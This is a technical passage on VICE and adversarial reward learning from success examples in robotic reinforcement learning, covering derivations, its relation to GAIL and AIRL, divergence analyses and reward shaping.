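log D − log(1 − D) = log p_θ(x) − log q(x) = f_θ(x) − log Z − log q(x) + const

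where f_θ(x) is the sum of f_θ along the trajectory. They treat log Z as one more adjustable number, which plays the part of the bias in the classifier's last layer. The log-odds then change with θ exactly as f_θ does. The derivative of log D with respect to the log-odds is 1 − D, and that of log(1 − D) is −D, so a training step that lowers the cross-entropy loss moves θ in the direction

E_data[ (1 − D) ∇f_θ ] − E_q[ D ∇f_θ ]

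Suppose the policy has caught up with the model, so that q = p_θ. Then D is 1/2 everywhere and the direction becomes

½ ( E_data[ ∇f_θ ] − E_{p_θ}[ ∇f_θ ] )

which is half the likelihood gradient. Training the classifier and maximising the likelihood are then the same thing up to step size.

Until the policy matches the model's distribution, D and 1 − D act as correcting weights. Finn and colleagues show that the classifier's gradient equals an importance-sampling estimate of the likelihood gradient. Importance sampling reweights samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. For example, if the policy produces x half as often as the model would, each occurrence counts double. The classifier's gradient equals this estimate rather than the exact likelihood gradient because the weights use the current model in place of the unknown density of the examples. Finn and colleagues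 also show that the value of Z that minimises the classifier's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the true constant, so Z doesn't have to be calculated separately.

The same log-odds serve as the policy's reward. Their average over the policy's trajectories is

E_q[ log p_θ(x) − log q(x) ] = −D_KL(q‖p_θ)

so raising it brings the policy closer to the distribution from which we need samples. In a deterministic world the log-odds equal Σ_t ( f_θ(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) plus a constant, since the transition probabilities cancel as before. This is the entropy-regularised objective with f_θ as the reward.

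VICE can't use this version as it stands, because a success example is a single moment with no trajectory attached. Fu, Luo and Levine had also found that classifying whole trajectories gave noisy estimates and poor learning. They replaced it with a version for single steps:

D_θ(s,a) = e^{f_θ(s,a)} / ( e^{f_θ(s,a)} + π(a|s) )

with log-odds f_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s). This has the same look as the trajectory formula, but it corrects only for how often the policy picks the action, and not for how often it visits the state.

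### Algorithm 1

The published pseudocode for VICE has eight lines:

1. Obtain success examples, each a state with an action.
2. Initialise a policy π and a classifier D_θ.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 7 for N rounds.
4. Run π and record the states and actions of each episode.
5. Train D_θ by logistic regression to separate the examples from the recorded states and actions.
6. Set log p̂(e=1|s,a) to log D_θ(s,a) − log(1 − D_θ(s,a)).
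7. Update π using this reward and the objective for the chosen query.
8. End the loop.

Line 5 is the likelihood step, and line 7 improves the sampler for the next likelihood step. For line 7, Fu and colleagues used a variant of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. TRPO is on-policy, so it learns only from data the current policy has just collected, and line 4 discards the previous round's data. Their simulated ant and pushing tasks each used 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, or about 10 million steps. Their maze task used 150 rounds of 5,000 steps.

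### What the policy step minimises

The classifier compares single states and actions, so the policy is trained to match the model's states and actions. Measuring the mismatch directly would require knowing how often the policy and the model visit each state. Fu and colleagues instead minimise the divergence between whole trajectories, which they prove is an upper bound on the mismatch.

For an AT query the bound follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence between two distributions over trajectories equals the divergence between their states and actions at step t, plus the average divergence of everything else in the trajectory given that step. The second part is never negative, so

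D_KL( q(s_t,a_t) ‖ p_θ(s_t,a_t|e_t=1) ) ≤ D_KL( q(τ) ‖ p_θ(τ|e_t=1) )

For ALL, the quantities to compare are averages over all T steps:

D_KL( (1/T) Σ_t q(s_t,a_t) ‖ (1/T) Σ_t p_θ(s_t,a_t|e_{1:T}=1) ) ≤ D_KL( q(τ) ‖ p_θ(τ|e_{1:T}=1) )

Averaging can only bring two families of distributions closer together, and the chain rule then applies to each step.

For ANY, let t* be the first step at which the event happens. The bound is

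D_KL( q(s_t*,a_t*) ‖ p_θ(s_t*,a_t*|t*≤T) ) ≤ D_KL( q(τ) ‖ p_θ(τ|t*≤T) )

Fu and colleagues prove this result by mixing over the possible values of t* with the same weights on both sides. This is a little awkward because a faster policy triggers the event earlier. A tidier proof draws t* separately for each trajectory, using the model's event probabilities and the same rule for q and p_θ. Adding t* then does not change the divergence, and the chain rule gives the result.

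In each case the right-hand side is −J(π) plus a constant, where J(π) is the objective from the previous section for that query. An ordinary policy update therefore lowers an upper bound on the mismatch, but the bound can be loose. If the model reaches the slot equally often from the left and right, and the policy always comes from the left, their final states can match perfectly while the trajectory divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. In a random environment the trajectory divergence may never reach zero, because the model's distribution depends on lucky outcomes that no policy can arrange.

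The queries also differ in the examples that they assume and in which of the agent's samples belong among the negatives.

| Query | Success examples assumed | Matching negatives |
|---|---|---|
| AT step t | State and action at step t, from runs in which the event happened then | Step t of each run |
| ALL | States and actions from every step of runs in which the event always held | Every step |
| ANY | State and action at the first step at which the event happened | The first step of each run at which the event happens |

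ALL thus assumes full demonstrations, and Fu and colleagues note that it amounts to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Only AT and ANY justify using single success states, but in their experiments Fu and colleagues supplied them for ALL as well as ANY. ANY is also difficult to use in practice because the agent never observes the event, so it would have to draw the first step at which the event happens from its own current estimate.

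### Where the algorithm departs from the derivation

Line 5 uses every recorded step as a negative instead of making the selection in the right-hand column, so it fits only the ALL query. Suppose the success examples all show the book in its slot, and the agent gets it there at step 40 of 100 and holds it. For an AT query about the final step, the matching negatives would all be slot states, and the classifier would output 1/2 for them. With every step included, slot states make up 60% of the negatives, so the ideal output for them is 1/1.6 = 0.625 and the log-odds are log(0.625/0.375) = 0.51. The states on the way to the slot appear among the negatives but never among the examples, so their log-odds are strongly negative. An agent that has to travel to the goal therefore can't make this classifier output 1/2 everywhere. This may be useful in practice, because the agent still has a reason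 to arrive early.

A deeper problem is the missing correction for state frequency. Let d(s) be the policy's state distribution, and multiply the top and bottom of the single-step classifier by it:

D_θ(s,a) = e^{f_θ(s,a)} d(s) / ( e^{f_θ(s,a)} d(s) + π(a|s) d(s) )

The second term in the denominator is the true frequency of (s,a) among the negatives. The numerator represents the model's frequency, but it uses the policy's state distribution instead of the model's. Changing θ changes which states the model would visit, but d(s) stays the same until the policy is updated, so the classifier uses the wrong state frequencies until then. Fu, Luo and Levine argue that the gradients agree once the policy is optimal for f. This also requires e^f to sum to 1 over the actions at each state, because it stands in for an action probability. That condition holds at their final solution, where f equals the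 logarithm of the expert's action probability, but not for an arbitrary reward during training.

With perfect training, the single-step classifier gives

f(s,a) = log p+(s,a) − log d(s)

where p+(s,a) is the frequency among the success examples. If the agent's share of time in the slot grows from 1% to 60%, f for the slot falls by log 60 = 4.1, although the book is just as much on the shelf as before. This is hard to square with reading f as the log-probability of an event.

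The right negatives would be the reference policy's states and actions. Bayes' rule in the form we started from gives p(s,a|e=1)/p(s,a) = p(e=1|s,a)/p(e=1), so a plain classifier with these negatives would have log-odds equal to the log event probability minus a constant. If the reference policy acts at random, this is the fixed classifier that VICE was meant to replace. In theory the fixed classifier estimates the quantity in the theorems, but it fails because random motion doesn't visit most of the relevant states. The adversarial loop collects data in those states, but its reward also subtracts log d(s). Removing that term would require estimating how often the policy visits each image, which is about as hard as the original problem.

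### A reviewer's objection

A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper by Fu and colleagues saw what looked like a big gap between theory and practice. If D(s,a) estimates the probability that the event happens, then the reward in the theorems is log D, but line 6 of the algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D). The reviewer also asked whether D was the classifier that contains π(a|s) or an ordinary one.

It's best to answer the second question first. D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the success examples rather than the policy, so 1 − D isn't the probability of failure. If D has the form e^f/(e^f + π), its log-odds are f − log π. Here f corresponds to the theorems' log p(e=1|s,a), and −log π is the entropy term already in the policy objective. The reviewer raised the score after reading the rebuttal.

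This reply fixes the idea, but the pseudocode still counts the entropy bonus twice. Line 6 defines log p̂(e=1|s,a) as f − log π, which already includes the entropy term −log π, and the objective in line 7 then adds an entropy bonus. Suppose a policy makes a single choice between two outcomes that make up 80% and 20% of the success examples. The ideal log-odds are log p+ − log π, where p+ is an outcome's share of the success examples. With an additional entropy bonus of weight α, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to p+^{1/(1+α)}. For α = 1, these are 67% and 33%. For the weights of 0.1 and 0.01 that Fu and colleagues used, the first outcome's probability is 77.9% and 79.8% respectively, so the double counting probably had little effect on their experiments.

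The ANY query has a further problem because its formula needs both p(e=1) and p(e=0) = 1 − p(e=1), but a classifier's odds can exceed 1. An output of D = 0.75 has odds of 3, which would make p(e=0) equal to −2. An implementation has to rescale or cap the values, and the halving example shows that the scale can change which path the agent prefers.

### Old data and missing actions

Running ten million steps on a physical arm is impractical, and a photograph of a finished task has no action attached. Singh, Yang and colleagues addressed both problems in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. To reduce the number of steps, they replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm for the entropy-regularised objective that learns from a replay buffer of stored transitions. They drew the classifier's negatives from the same buffer. To supply the missing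 actions, they sampled one from the current policy for each success image.

The buffer contains states from every policy since the start of training. Recovering the original objective would require weighting each negative by the ratio of its frequency under the current policy to its frequency in the buffer. A state that takes up 10% of the current policy's time and 1% of the buffer would get a weight of ten. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) described this correction for imitation learning but left it out of their method because the ratio is hard to estimate and makes the updates noisy. Their method worked well without it and needed, on average, a tenth of the usual interaction with the environment.

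Singh, Yang and colleagues cite that result as practical support for dropping the weights, and Finn and colleagues as theoretical support. The theoretical support is weaker than it looks, because Finn and colleagues allow old samples but say in a footnote that q should then be a combined density over the past policies. The 2019 classifier takes its negatives from the old policies but uses only the current π(a|s) in the formula. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, warn that without the weights, nothing guarantees that the policy will match the target distribution, especially when the buffer is far from the current policy. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) repeats the warning.

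In an example with two states, the success examples are split 80/20 between them, and the agent already visits the states in that proportion. Half of the buffer comes from an earlier policy with a 60/40 split, so the buffer's overall split is 70/30. The log density ratios are log(0.8/0.7) = 0.13 for the first state and log(0.2/0.3) = −0.41 for the second, which gives the agent a reason to move away from the correct proportion. With half of the buffer still old, the buffer would reach 80/20 only if the agent spent all its time in the first state. If the policy stopped changing and the buffer kept filling, the old data's share would eventually become negligible, but a robot that trains for a few hours may never reach that point. For success examples this overshoot is often harmless or even useful, since it pushes the agent towards states it has visited too little. Old negatives also keep failures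 that the agent no longer produces in the classifier's training data. Fu, Luo and Levine had already mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds for a similar reason.

### What f(s) converges to

Singh, Yang and colleagues let f depend on the state alone and use f(s) as the reward, while the classifier still contains π(a|s):

D(s,a) = e^{f(s)} / ( e^{f(s)} + π(a|s) )

They state that f recovers the log event probability at convergence. To check, suppose first that the negatives come from the current policy. At a given state the positives and negatives then have the same distribution of actions. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to f(s) to zero gives

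E_{a~π}[ D(s,a) ] = p+(s) / ( p+(s) + d(s) )

If the policy chooses evenly among k actions, D is the same for all of them, and

f(s) = log p+(s) − log d(s) − log k

For a uniform choice, log k is the entropy of the policy. In general, f(s) is roughly the log density ratio minus the policy's entropy at that state. For example, if a state is exactly as common among the examples as among the negatives, f is −0.69 when the policy there is split 50/50 between two actions, −0.28 when it is split 90/10, and 0 when it has no randomness. The agent therefore receives less reward in states where its policy is more random, regardless of their relevance to the task. An entropy bonus of weight 1 roughly cancels this penalty on average, but other weights leave part of it in place.

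Old actions from the buffer distort f further. In a state that is again equally common in both sets, suppose the policy now picks one action 99% of the time but used to choose evenly. Fresh negatives would give f = −0.03, but negatives from the old policy give −0.69, because the classifier confidently misclassifies old actions that the current policy now rarely takes, and training lowers f to reduce that error.

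Singh, Yang and colleagues also argue that sampling the actions leaves the fixed point of training unchanged, because at convergence the policy approaches the expert's and its sampled actions have the same distribution as the true ones. This argument assumes the convergence it should prove. Replacing the true actions with sampled ones changes nothing if the policy has already reached the expert's, but training relied on the true actions to bring it there.

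Suppose an expert holds a book in its slot gently 90% of the time and firmly 10% of the time, and both grips look the same on camera. With the expert's true actions and a reward f(s,a), the classifier favours the same 90/10 split. With actions sampled from the policy and a reward f(s,a), the ideal f equals the policy's log-probabilities, so any split is a fixed point. With f(s), which the 2019 algorithm uses, both grips get the same reward and the entropy bonus moves the policy to 50/50. The expert's split is then not a fixed point, even if the person supplies true actions.

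So the claim is wrong about recovering an expert's policy. That hardly matters when learning from photographs, because a person who shelves the book by hand takes no robot actions that could be recovered. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) gives as a reason to choose VICE over methods that match states and actions together that the robot may act differently from the demonstrator as long as it ends up in similar states.

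### The state-only version in common use

Once the positives' actions come from the agent itself, they tell the classifier nothing about the task. The simplest course is to drop both the actions and π(a|s), and to train an ordinary classifier D(s). In outline:

```
Input: success examples G (states or images)
Initialise policy π, value function Q, classifier D, empty buffer R

repeat
    run π for a number of steps; store each (s, a, s') in R

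    repeat K times
        draw equal batches of positives from G and negatives from R
        update D to lower
            − mean log D(positives) − mean log(1 − D(negatives))
            + regularisation

    repeat M times
        draw transitions (s, a, s') from R
        compute r(s) from the current D
        update Q and π off-policy, with an entropy bonus
```

The transitions go into the buffer without rewards, because a reward from an old classifier would soon be out of date. In the simulated tasks of *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, K = 10 classifier updates per 1,000 steps of experience worked best for nearly all combinations of task and method, with batches of 256. With perfect training, the log-odds of D(s) are log p+(s) − log d_R(s), where d_R is the state distribution of the buffer. The reward no longer includes the policy's entropy,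 which the actor-critic algorithm adds once.

Robot papers vary the data they use. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses success images for robots that practise without anyone resetting the scene. *Self-Improving Robots* takes the last few states of each demonstration as positives. *REBOOT* (2023) starts the buffer with data from other objects and tasks. A classifier trained on goal images for the new task gives nearly all of this old data a negligible reward, so the agent learns little from it.

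The papers also define r(s) differently. *REBOOT* uses log D, *Self-Improving Robots* uses −log(1 − D), and line 6 of the original algorithm uses their sum, log D − log(1 − D).

| Classifier output D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

All three rewards rank states in the same order, but their sign matters if an episode can end early. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed that an agent with the always-positive reward −log(1 − D) may circle near the goal to keep collecting it. At D = 0.5 and a discount of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 69, while the agent receives nothing after the episode ends. With log D, every reward is negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode quickly, even by failing. The log-odds can have either sign, but early in training the classifier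 easily distinguishes the agent's states from the success examples, so the rewards are mostly negative and again favour ending the episode quickly. Fixed-length episodes remove the incentive to prolong or shorten them.

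## Theory: how far the method equals adversarial imitation from states alone

Fu and colleagues took VICE's training loop from adversarial imitation, in which a policy learns against a classifier trained to distinguish its behaviour from an expert's. They write "Our objective is imitation" when introducing how to learn event probabilities. As a program, VICE is little more than adversarial imitation with photographs in place of demonstrations. The two differ in what the examples contain and in what a person wants the agent to do with them.

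### Matching an expert's states and actions

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that inferring a reward from demonstrations and then training a policy on it amounts to finding a policy that visits states and takes actions as often as the expert does. Their measure of "how often" is the occupancy

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

which is the state distribution d(s) extended to actions, with later steps discounted and without rescaling to sum to 1. No two policies share an occupancy, because dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over actions gives back π(a|s). An agent that matches the expert's occupancy has therefore recovered the expert's policy.

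Exact matching is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, since the agent would have to avoid every state that the demonstrations happen to miss. The method, usually called GAIL, instead penalises the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D_JS(p, d) = D_KL(p‖m) + D_KL(d‖m), where m = (p + d)/2

(Many textbooks halve this.) It is zero when p and d are equal, and reaches its maximum of 2 log 2 = 1.39 when they have no states in common. A classifier can estimate it. If we put the ideal output D = p/(p + d) into the classifier's objective, we get

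E_p[ log D ] + E_d[ log(1 − D) ] = D_JS(p, d) − 2 log 2

so the more easily the best classifier separates the two sets, the further apart they are. GAIL alternates between improving the classifier and taking a TRPO step that makes the policy harder to tell from the expert. On the harder simulated tasks, such as running with a humanoid body, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, but it needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

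Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to recover a reward as well as a policy. GAIL's classifier can't provide that reward because it outputs 1/2 everywhere by the end of training. AIRL uses the single-step classifier and log-odds reward that VICE later adopted, and keeps the final f as the learned reward. AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well at imitation. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239 on a simulated ant and GAIL scored 1,359; on a running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL scored 1,643.

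### Removing the actions

The original VICE algorithm is AIRL with success states and their actions as the positive examples. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) describes VICE and AIRL as the same algorithm, intended for different data.

The state-only version takes one more step. Suppose that an imitation method keeps its expert demonstrations but has a classifier D(s) that ignores actions. Its loss is

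L = − Σ_{s,a} p_E(s,a) log D(s) − Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) log(1 − D(s))

where p_E is the expert's distribution. Since D(s) is the same for every action, we can add up the actions first:

L = − Σ_s p_E(s) log D(s) − Σ_s d(s) log(1 − D(s))

Only the expert's state distribution, p_E(s), is left. Replacing it with p+(s), the distribution of the success examples, gives the loss of state-only VICE. The policy step is also the same, so the two methods differ only in the data they use.

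Imitation researchers dropped the actions mainly because videos of people don't record motor commands. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) gave the classifier pairs of successive states (s, s') and found that the agent did about as well as with methods that see the expert's actions. They chose pairs because a distribution over single states doesn't determine behaviour, especially in cyclic tasks. In a ring of four cells, for example, an agent that walks clockwise spends a quarter of its time in each cell, and so does one that walks anticlockwise. A classifier can tell the two apart from pairs of states but not from single states. Different policies can still produce the same transitions when two actions have the same effect, which Torabi and colleagues accept because they care only about the effect.

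*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) uses a classifier D(s) on single states and is the imitation method closest to VICE.

| Method | Positives | Classifier input |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Expert's states and actions | (s, a) |
| AIRL | Expert's states and actions | (s, a), with π(a\|s) built in |
| Original VICE | Success states with actions | (s, a), with π(a\|s) built in |
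| Torabi and colleagues | Expert's transitions | (s, s') |
| *Incomplete Demonstrations* | Expert's states | s |
| State-only VICE | Success states | s |

A success photograph has no next state, so VICE can't use pairs of consecutive states. Single photographs are enough to specify a task like putting a book on a shelf, but they can't specify stirring a pot clockwise unless the state also includes velocity. Fu, Luo and Levine saw a similar loss of performance when they restricted AIRL's reward to the state, apart from a shaping term. The cheetah's score fell from 1,840 to 892, though the ant's fell only from 1,239 to 1,089.

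Later papers mostly assume that VICE and adversarial imitation are related. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes reinforcement learning with a success classifier as essentially equivalent to training a generative adversarial network. The 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues places adversarial methods under learning from demonstrations and treats learning from goal states separately; VICE applies the training loop of the demonstration methods to the data of the goal methods. Newer theory extends GAIL in other directions. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several agents, describes GAIL as Jensen–Shannon matching of states and actions, so it doesn't settle what happens when the examples are single success states.

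### Which divergence each reward reduces

The three rewards in use, log D, −log(1 − D) and their sum, correspond to different measures of mismatch.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe imitation methods with a family of measures called f-divergences, which compare two distributions through their ratio:

D_f(p‖d) = Σ_s d(s) f( p(s)/d(s) )

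Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL divergence, D_KL(d‖p), which AIRL has been shown to minimise. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which comes from another choice of f.

We can check this for the state-only classifier. Suppose the policy changes slightly, so that its share of time in state s changes by δ(s). The shares must still add up to 1, so the δ(s) sum to zero. With p short for p+(s) and d for d(s), the reverse KL divergence changes by

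Σ_s δ(s) ( log(d/p) + 1 ) = − Σ_s δ(s) ( log D(s) − log(1 − D(s)) )

where the 1 disappears because the changes sum to zero. A small policy step that raises the average log-odds, with the classifier held fixed, therefore lowers D_KL(d‖p+) by the same amount. Differentiating the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the same way leaves log(2d/(p + d)), which is log(1 − D) plus a constant, so the reward −log(1 − D) lowers D_JS.

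The reward log D is the log-odds minus −log(1 − D). The measure it lowers is therefore the difference between the other two, and this simplifies nicely:

D_KL(d‖p+) − D_JS(p+, d) = 2 D_KL(m‖p+)

where m is again the even mixture of examples and agent states. This is also never negative, and zero only at a perfect match.

The labels are easy to get wrong here. Ho and Ermon label the policy's samples 1 and use log D as a cost to minimize. If the expert has label 1, as in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), the corresponding reward is −log(1 − D). Ghasemipour and colleagues also give the expert label 1 but write GAIL's reward as log D. By the derivation above, maximizing that reward minimizes a different divergence.

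These results assume a perfect classifier that is retrained between small policy steps. An agent trained to convergence on a frozen classifier would go to the highest-scoring state it could reach and stay there.

The reverse KL divergence can also be split up:

−D_KL(d‖p+) = E_d[ log p+(s) ] + H(d)

where H(d) is the entropy of the state distribution. So the log-odds reward favours states that are common among the examples, and also favours spreading time over many states. The event model has nothing like the second term, since its entropy bonus concerns actions.

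If some policy can match the examples exactly, all three rewards have the same best solution, which may partly explain why GAIL and AIRL scored so similarly. The target states don't have to come from an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues specified target state distributions by hand and trained simulated arms to push objects without demonstrations or a reward function. They also compared adversarial imitation with simply copying the expert's actions, and concluded that matching the states accounts for most of adversarial imitation's advantage. Both results suggest that state-only matching is a sound basis for control, although a target that the agent can't match is a harder case.

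### When no policy can match the examples

The time an agent spends in a state must come from somewhere: either it started there or it arrived from another state. With shares that sum to 1, the constraint is

d(s) = (1 − γ) p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') d(s',a')

where p_0 is the distribution of starting states. An expert's distribution satisfies this automatically if the expert has the same body and starting states as the agent, because some policy produced it. A pile of success photographs usually doesn't. With γ = 0.99 and a single starting state, that state always keeps at least 1% of the agent's time. If the slot is 50 steps away, the journey takes up about 40%. But none of these states appear in the photographs. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same point when they note that exact matching would mean spending every step in a success state.

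The agent can't match the success examples exactly, so it can only get as close as possible. Suppose it reaches the slot at step 40 of 100, without discounting, and holds the book there. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from a set of slot photographs is 0.33. Arriving at step 20 lowers it to 0.15. The reverse KL divergence is infinite in both cases, but a real network's log-odds stay finite, so the agent still benefits from arriving sooner. A robot that shelves the book quickly and leaves it there therefore produces the closest reachable distribution, and this is also the behavior the person wanted.

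It works much less well when success is brief. If the task is to throw a ball through a hoop, the ball may be in the hoop for one step out of 100. The divergence is then 1.33 for an agent that scores every time and 1.39 for one that never does. Nearly all the scoring agent's mismatch comes from the ball's flight and from whatever the robot does afterwards, and the agent could reduce it further by keeping the ball in the hoop.

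Sometimes the agent can't reproduce even the final states. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot had to reach a red object whose size changed at random each episode, so it could never recreate a success image exactly. All the classifier-based methods they tested still made some progress, which the theory of exact matching doesn't explain. Presumably the networks had learned something about the gripper touching a red object, a coarser criterion than the distribution of the images.

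### Matching is not maximising

Now suppose that the agent could match the examples. A person photographs a mug on the left coaster 80 times and on the right coaster 20 times, and would be happy with either. A robot that always uses the left coaster succeeds every time. However, if the classifier compares final states, the left coaster has a log-odds of log(0.8/1) = −0.22, while that of the unused right coaster grows without limit. The reward therefore pushes the robot towards an 80/20 split, where both log-odds are zero. Measured by the reverse KL divergence, always choosing left is exactly as far from that split as choosing by a fair coin toss (both are about 0.22).

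Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) raise the same concern about imitation learning in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. They argue that when a task can be done in several ways, imitating any one of them is often enough, and they show that GAIL often interpolates between them. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, for example, the average path hits the obstacle. They recommend the reverse KL divergence, which strongly penalises states that the expert never visits. For a policy too simple to represent both ways, it favours picking one. In the coaster example, such a policy would pick left, because always choosing right has a higher divergence, 1.61. But a policy that can represent the 80/20 split still minimises the divergence by reproducing it.

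When both outcomes are equally easy, the split costs nothing in success. The cost appears when one is harder. Say that attempts at the left coaster succeed 95% of the time and attempts at the right one 50%, and that one photograph in a thousand shows a failure by mistake, which keeps the divergences finite. With a perfect classifier on final states and no entropy bonus, we can find the best mixture of attempts for each reward:

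| Reward | Divergence it lowers | Attempts at left coaster | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | D_KL(d‖p+) | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| −log(1 − D) | D_JS(p+, d) | 85% | 88% |
| log D | 2 D_KL(m‖p+) | 100% | 95% |

An agent that maximised success would always go left and succeed 95% of the time. The reward log D gives the same behaviour here, and the log-odds reward of the original VICE comes close, because both penalise failures heavily and the right coaster produces many of them. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it penalises failures only mildly, and the agent stays nearer to the 80/20 split and succeeds seven percentage points less often. The objection to matching is correct in principle, but how much it matters depends a good deal on the reward used.

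### The argument that example-based control is a different problem

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that learning from success examples shouldn't count as imitation. They define example-based control as maximising the probability of success at a randomly drawn future step. This is Toussaint and Storkey's objective, and it has no logarithm. Under this objective, if a mug is equally safe on either of two coasters, the agent may use whichever it can reach sooner.

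The difficulty is that success examples alone don't determine p(e=1|s). The Bayes' rule behind VICE, with the user in place of the reference policy, gives

p(e=1|s) = p_U(s|e=1) p_U(e=1) / p_U(s)

where p_U describes the states that the user visited, successfully or not, while collecting the examples. Nobody records p_U(s). Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who usually tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. To add some numbers, suppose 90% of the photographs show the high shelf and 10% the low one, and the robot has so far spent equal time at both. The classifier's odds are then nine times higher for the high shelf, although both shelves are equally good and the high one may be much harder for the robot to reach.

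In general, the classifier's odds equal p(e=1|s) p_U(s) / (p_U(e=1) d(s)). They are proportional to the success probability only if the user and the agent visit each state equally often. Eysenbach and colleagues criticize earlier work, including VICE, for relying on this assumption without stating it.

This is a good argument against reading the VICE reward as a probability of success. As an argument that the two problems are separate, it is weaker. Their own algorithm, recursive classification of examples, which learns a value function directly from the examples, starts from a very similar assumption: that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's stored data. To avoid it, they also consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks p_U to make the agent's policy look as bad as possible. The agent's guaranteed score is then

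p_U(e=1) · ( Σ_s √( p+(s) d(s) ) )²

The sum is largest when d = p+, and Eysenbach and colleagues prove that maximising this score is the same as minimising the squared Hellinger distance, another f-divergence. The proof lets the implied event probabilities exceed 1, which makes little difference if the user's successes are rare. In the coaster example, always going left guarantees 0.8 times the user's overall success rate, while the 80/20 split guarantees the full rate. An agent that knows nothing about how the user collected the examples therefore has a reason to match them. Intuitively, if the left-coaster photographs turn out to be mislabelled, a robot that sometimes uses the right coaster still succeeds some of the time.

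A small experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. In a two-dimensional navigation task with two groups of success states, the paper's algorithm went straight to the nearer group when it learned from a fixed, uniform set of transitions. When it kept collecting new data with its current policy, the final policy visited both groups. As in VICE, the scores of often-visited states fall, so the other group's scores become higher by comparison. Any method that keeps drawing its negatives from the current policy probably drifts towards matching the distribution of success states, even if it was designed for another objective.

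### What the ANY query was meant to settle

A defender of VICE can reply that most of these objections apply to the ALL query, which Fu and colleagues liken to the occupancy matching of Ho and Ermon. Under the ANY query, the examples and the matching negatives are both first moments of success, so the states leading up to success no longer count as a mismatch. In the ball-and-hoop example, the classifier would receive a single frame per throw, and an agent that always scored could match the examples perfectly.

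That deals with the travel problem on paper, though not in the published algorithm, which uses every recorded step as a negative.

Even in theory, the ANY query still pulls the policy towards the 80/20 split. If the classifier and policy steps both work perfectly, the agent's first successes have the same distribution as the examples, so 80% of them are on the left coaster. Suppose random motion brings the mug to each coaster equally often. To reproduce the split, the model must give the left coaster four times the event probability of the right one, such as 0.8 and 0.2, although a mug on either coaster is a success. The two probabilities would be equal only if the person's examples had the same mix of outcomes as the reference policy's successes. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same assumption about p_U, in different notation.

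A defender of the method can still reply that, in practice, the person who takes the photographs chooses the mix of outcomes. Many robot tasks have only one outcome to photograph. If a task has several and one is much harder for the robot to reach, the person can leave that one out.

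## Theory: when the learned reward guides the agent and when it goes flat

The agent has to find its own way to the outcomes a person photographs. This is much easier if the reward rises along the route. Adding reward at intermediate states for this purpose is called reward shaping. Fu and colleagues credit VICE with shaping the reward automatically, because it did better in two simulated tasks than an agent trained on the true success signal. The ideal classifier assumed in the derivations has no such effect, so the shaping must come from something else.

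### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra reward can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out when it doesn't. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on their paper, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short row of states. Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step to the right then gives 2 and a step to the left still gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, enough round trips give more reward than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

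Ng, Harada and Russell give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the following reward for moving from s to s':

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each state in the row, a step right gains 3 and a step left loses 3. A round trip then costs 2, as it did originally. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel in pairs:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t ( γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

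*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains when the first term on the right can be ignored. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero if Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can make it zero by setting Φ to zero at every terminal state. The remaining term, −Φ(s_0), is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This also holds with an entropy bonus, because shaping doesn't change the bonus.

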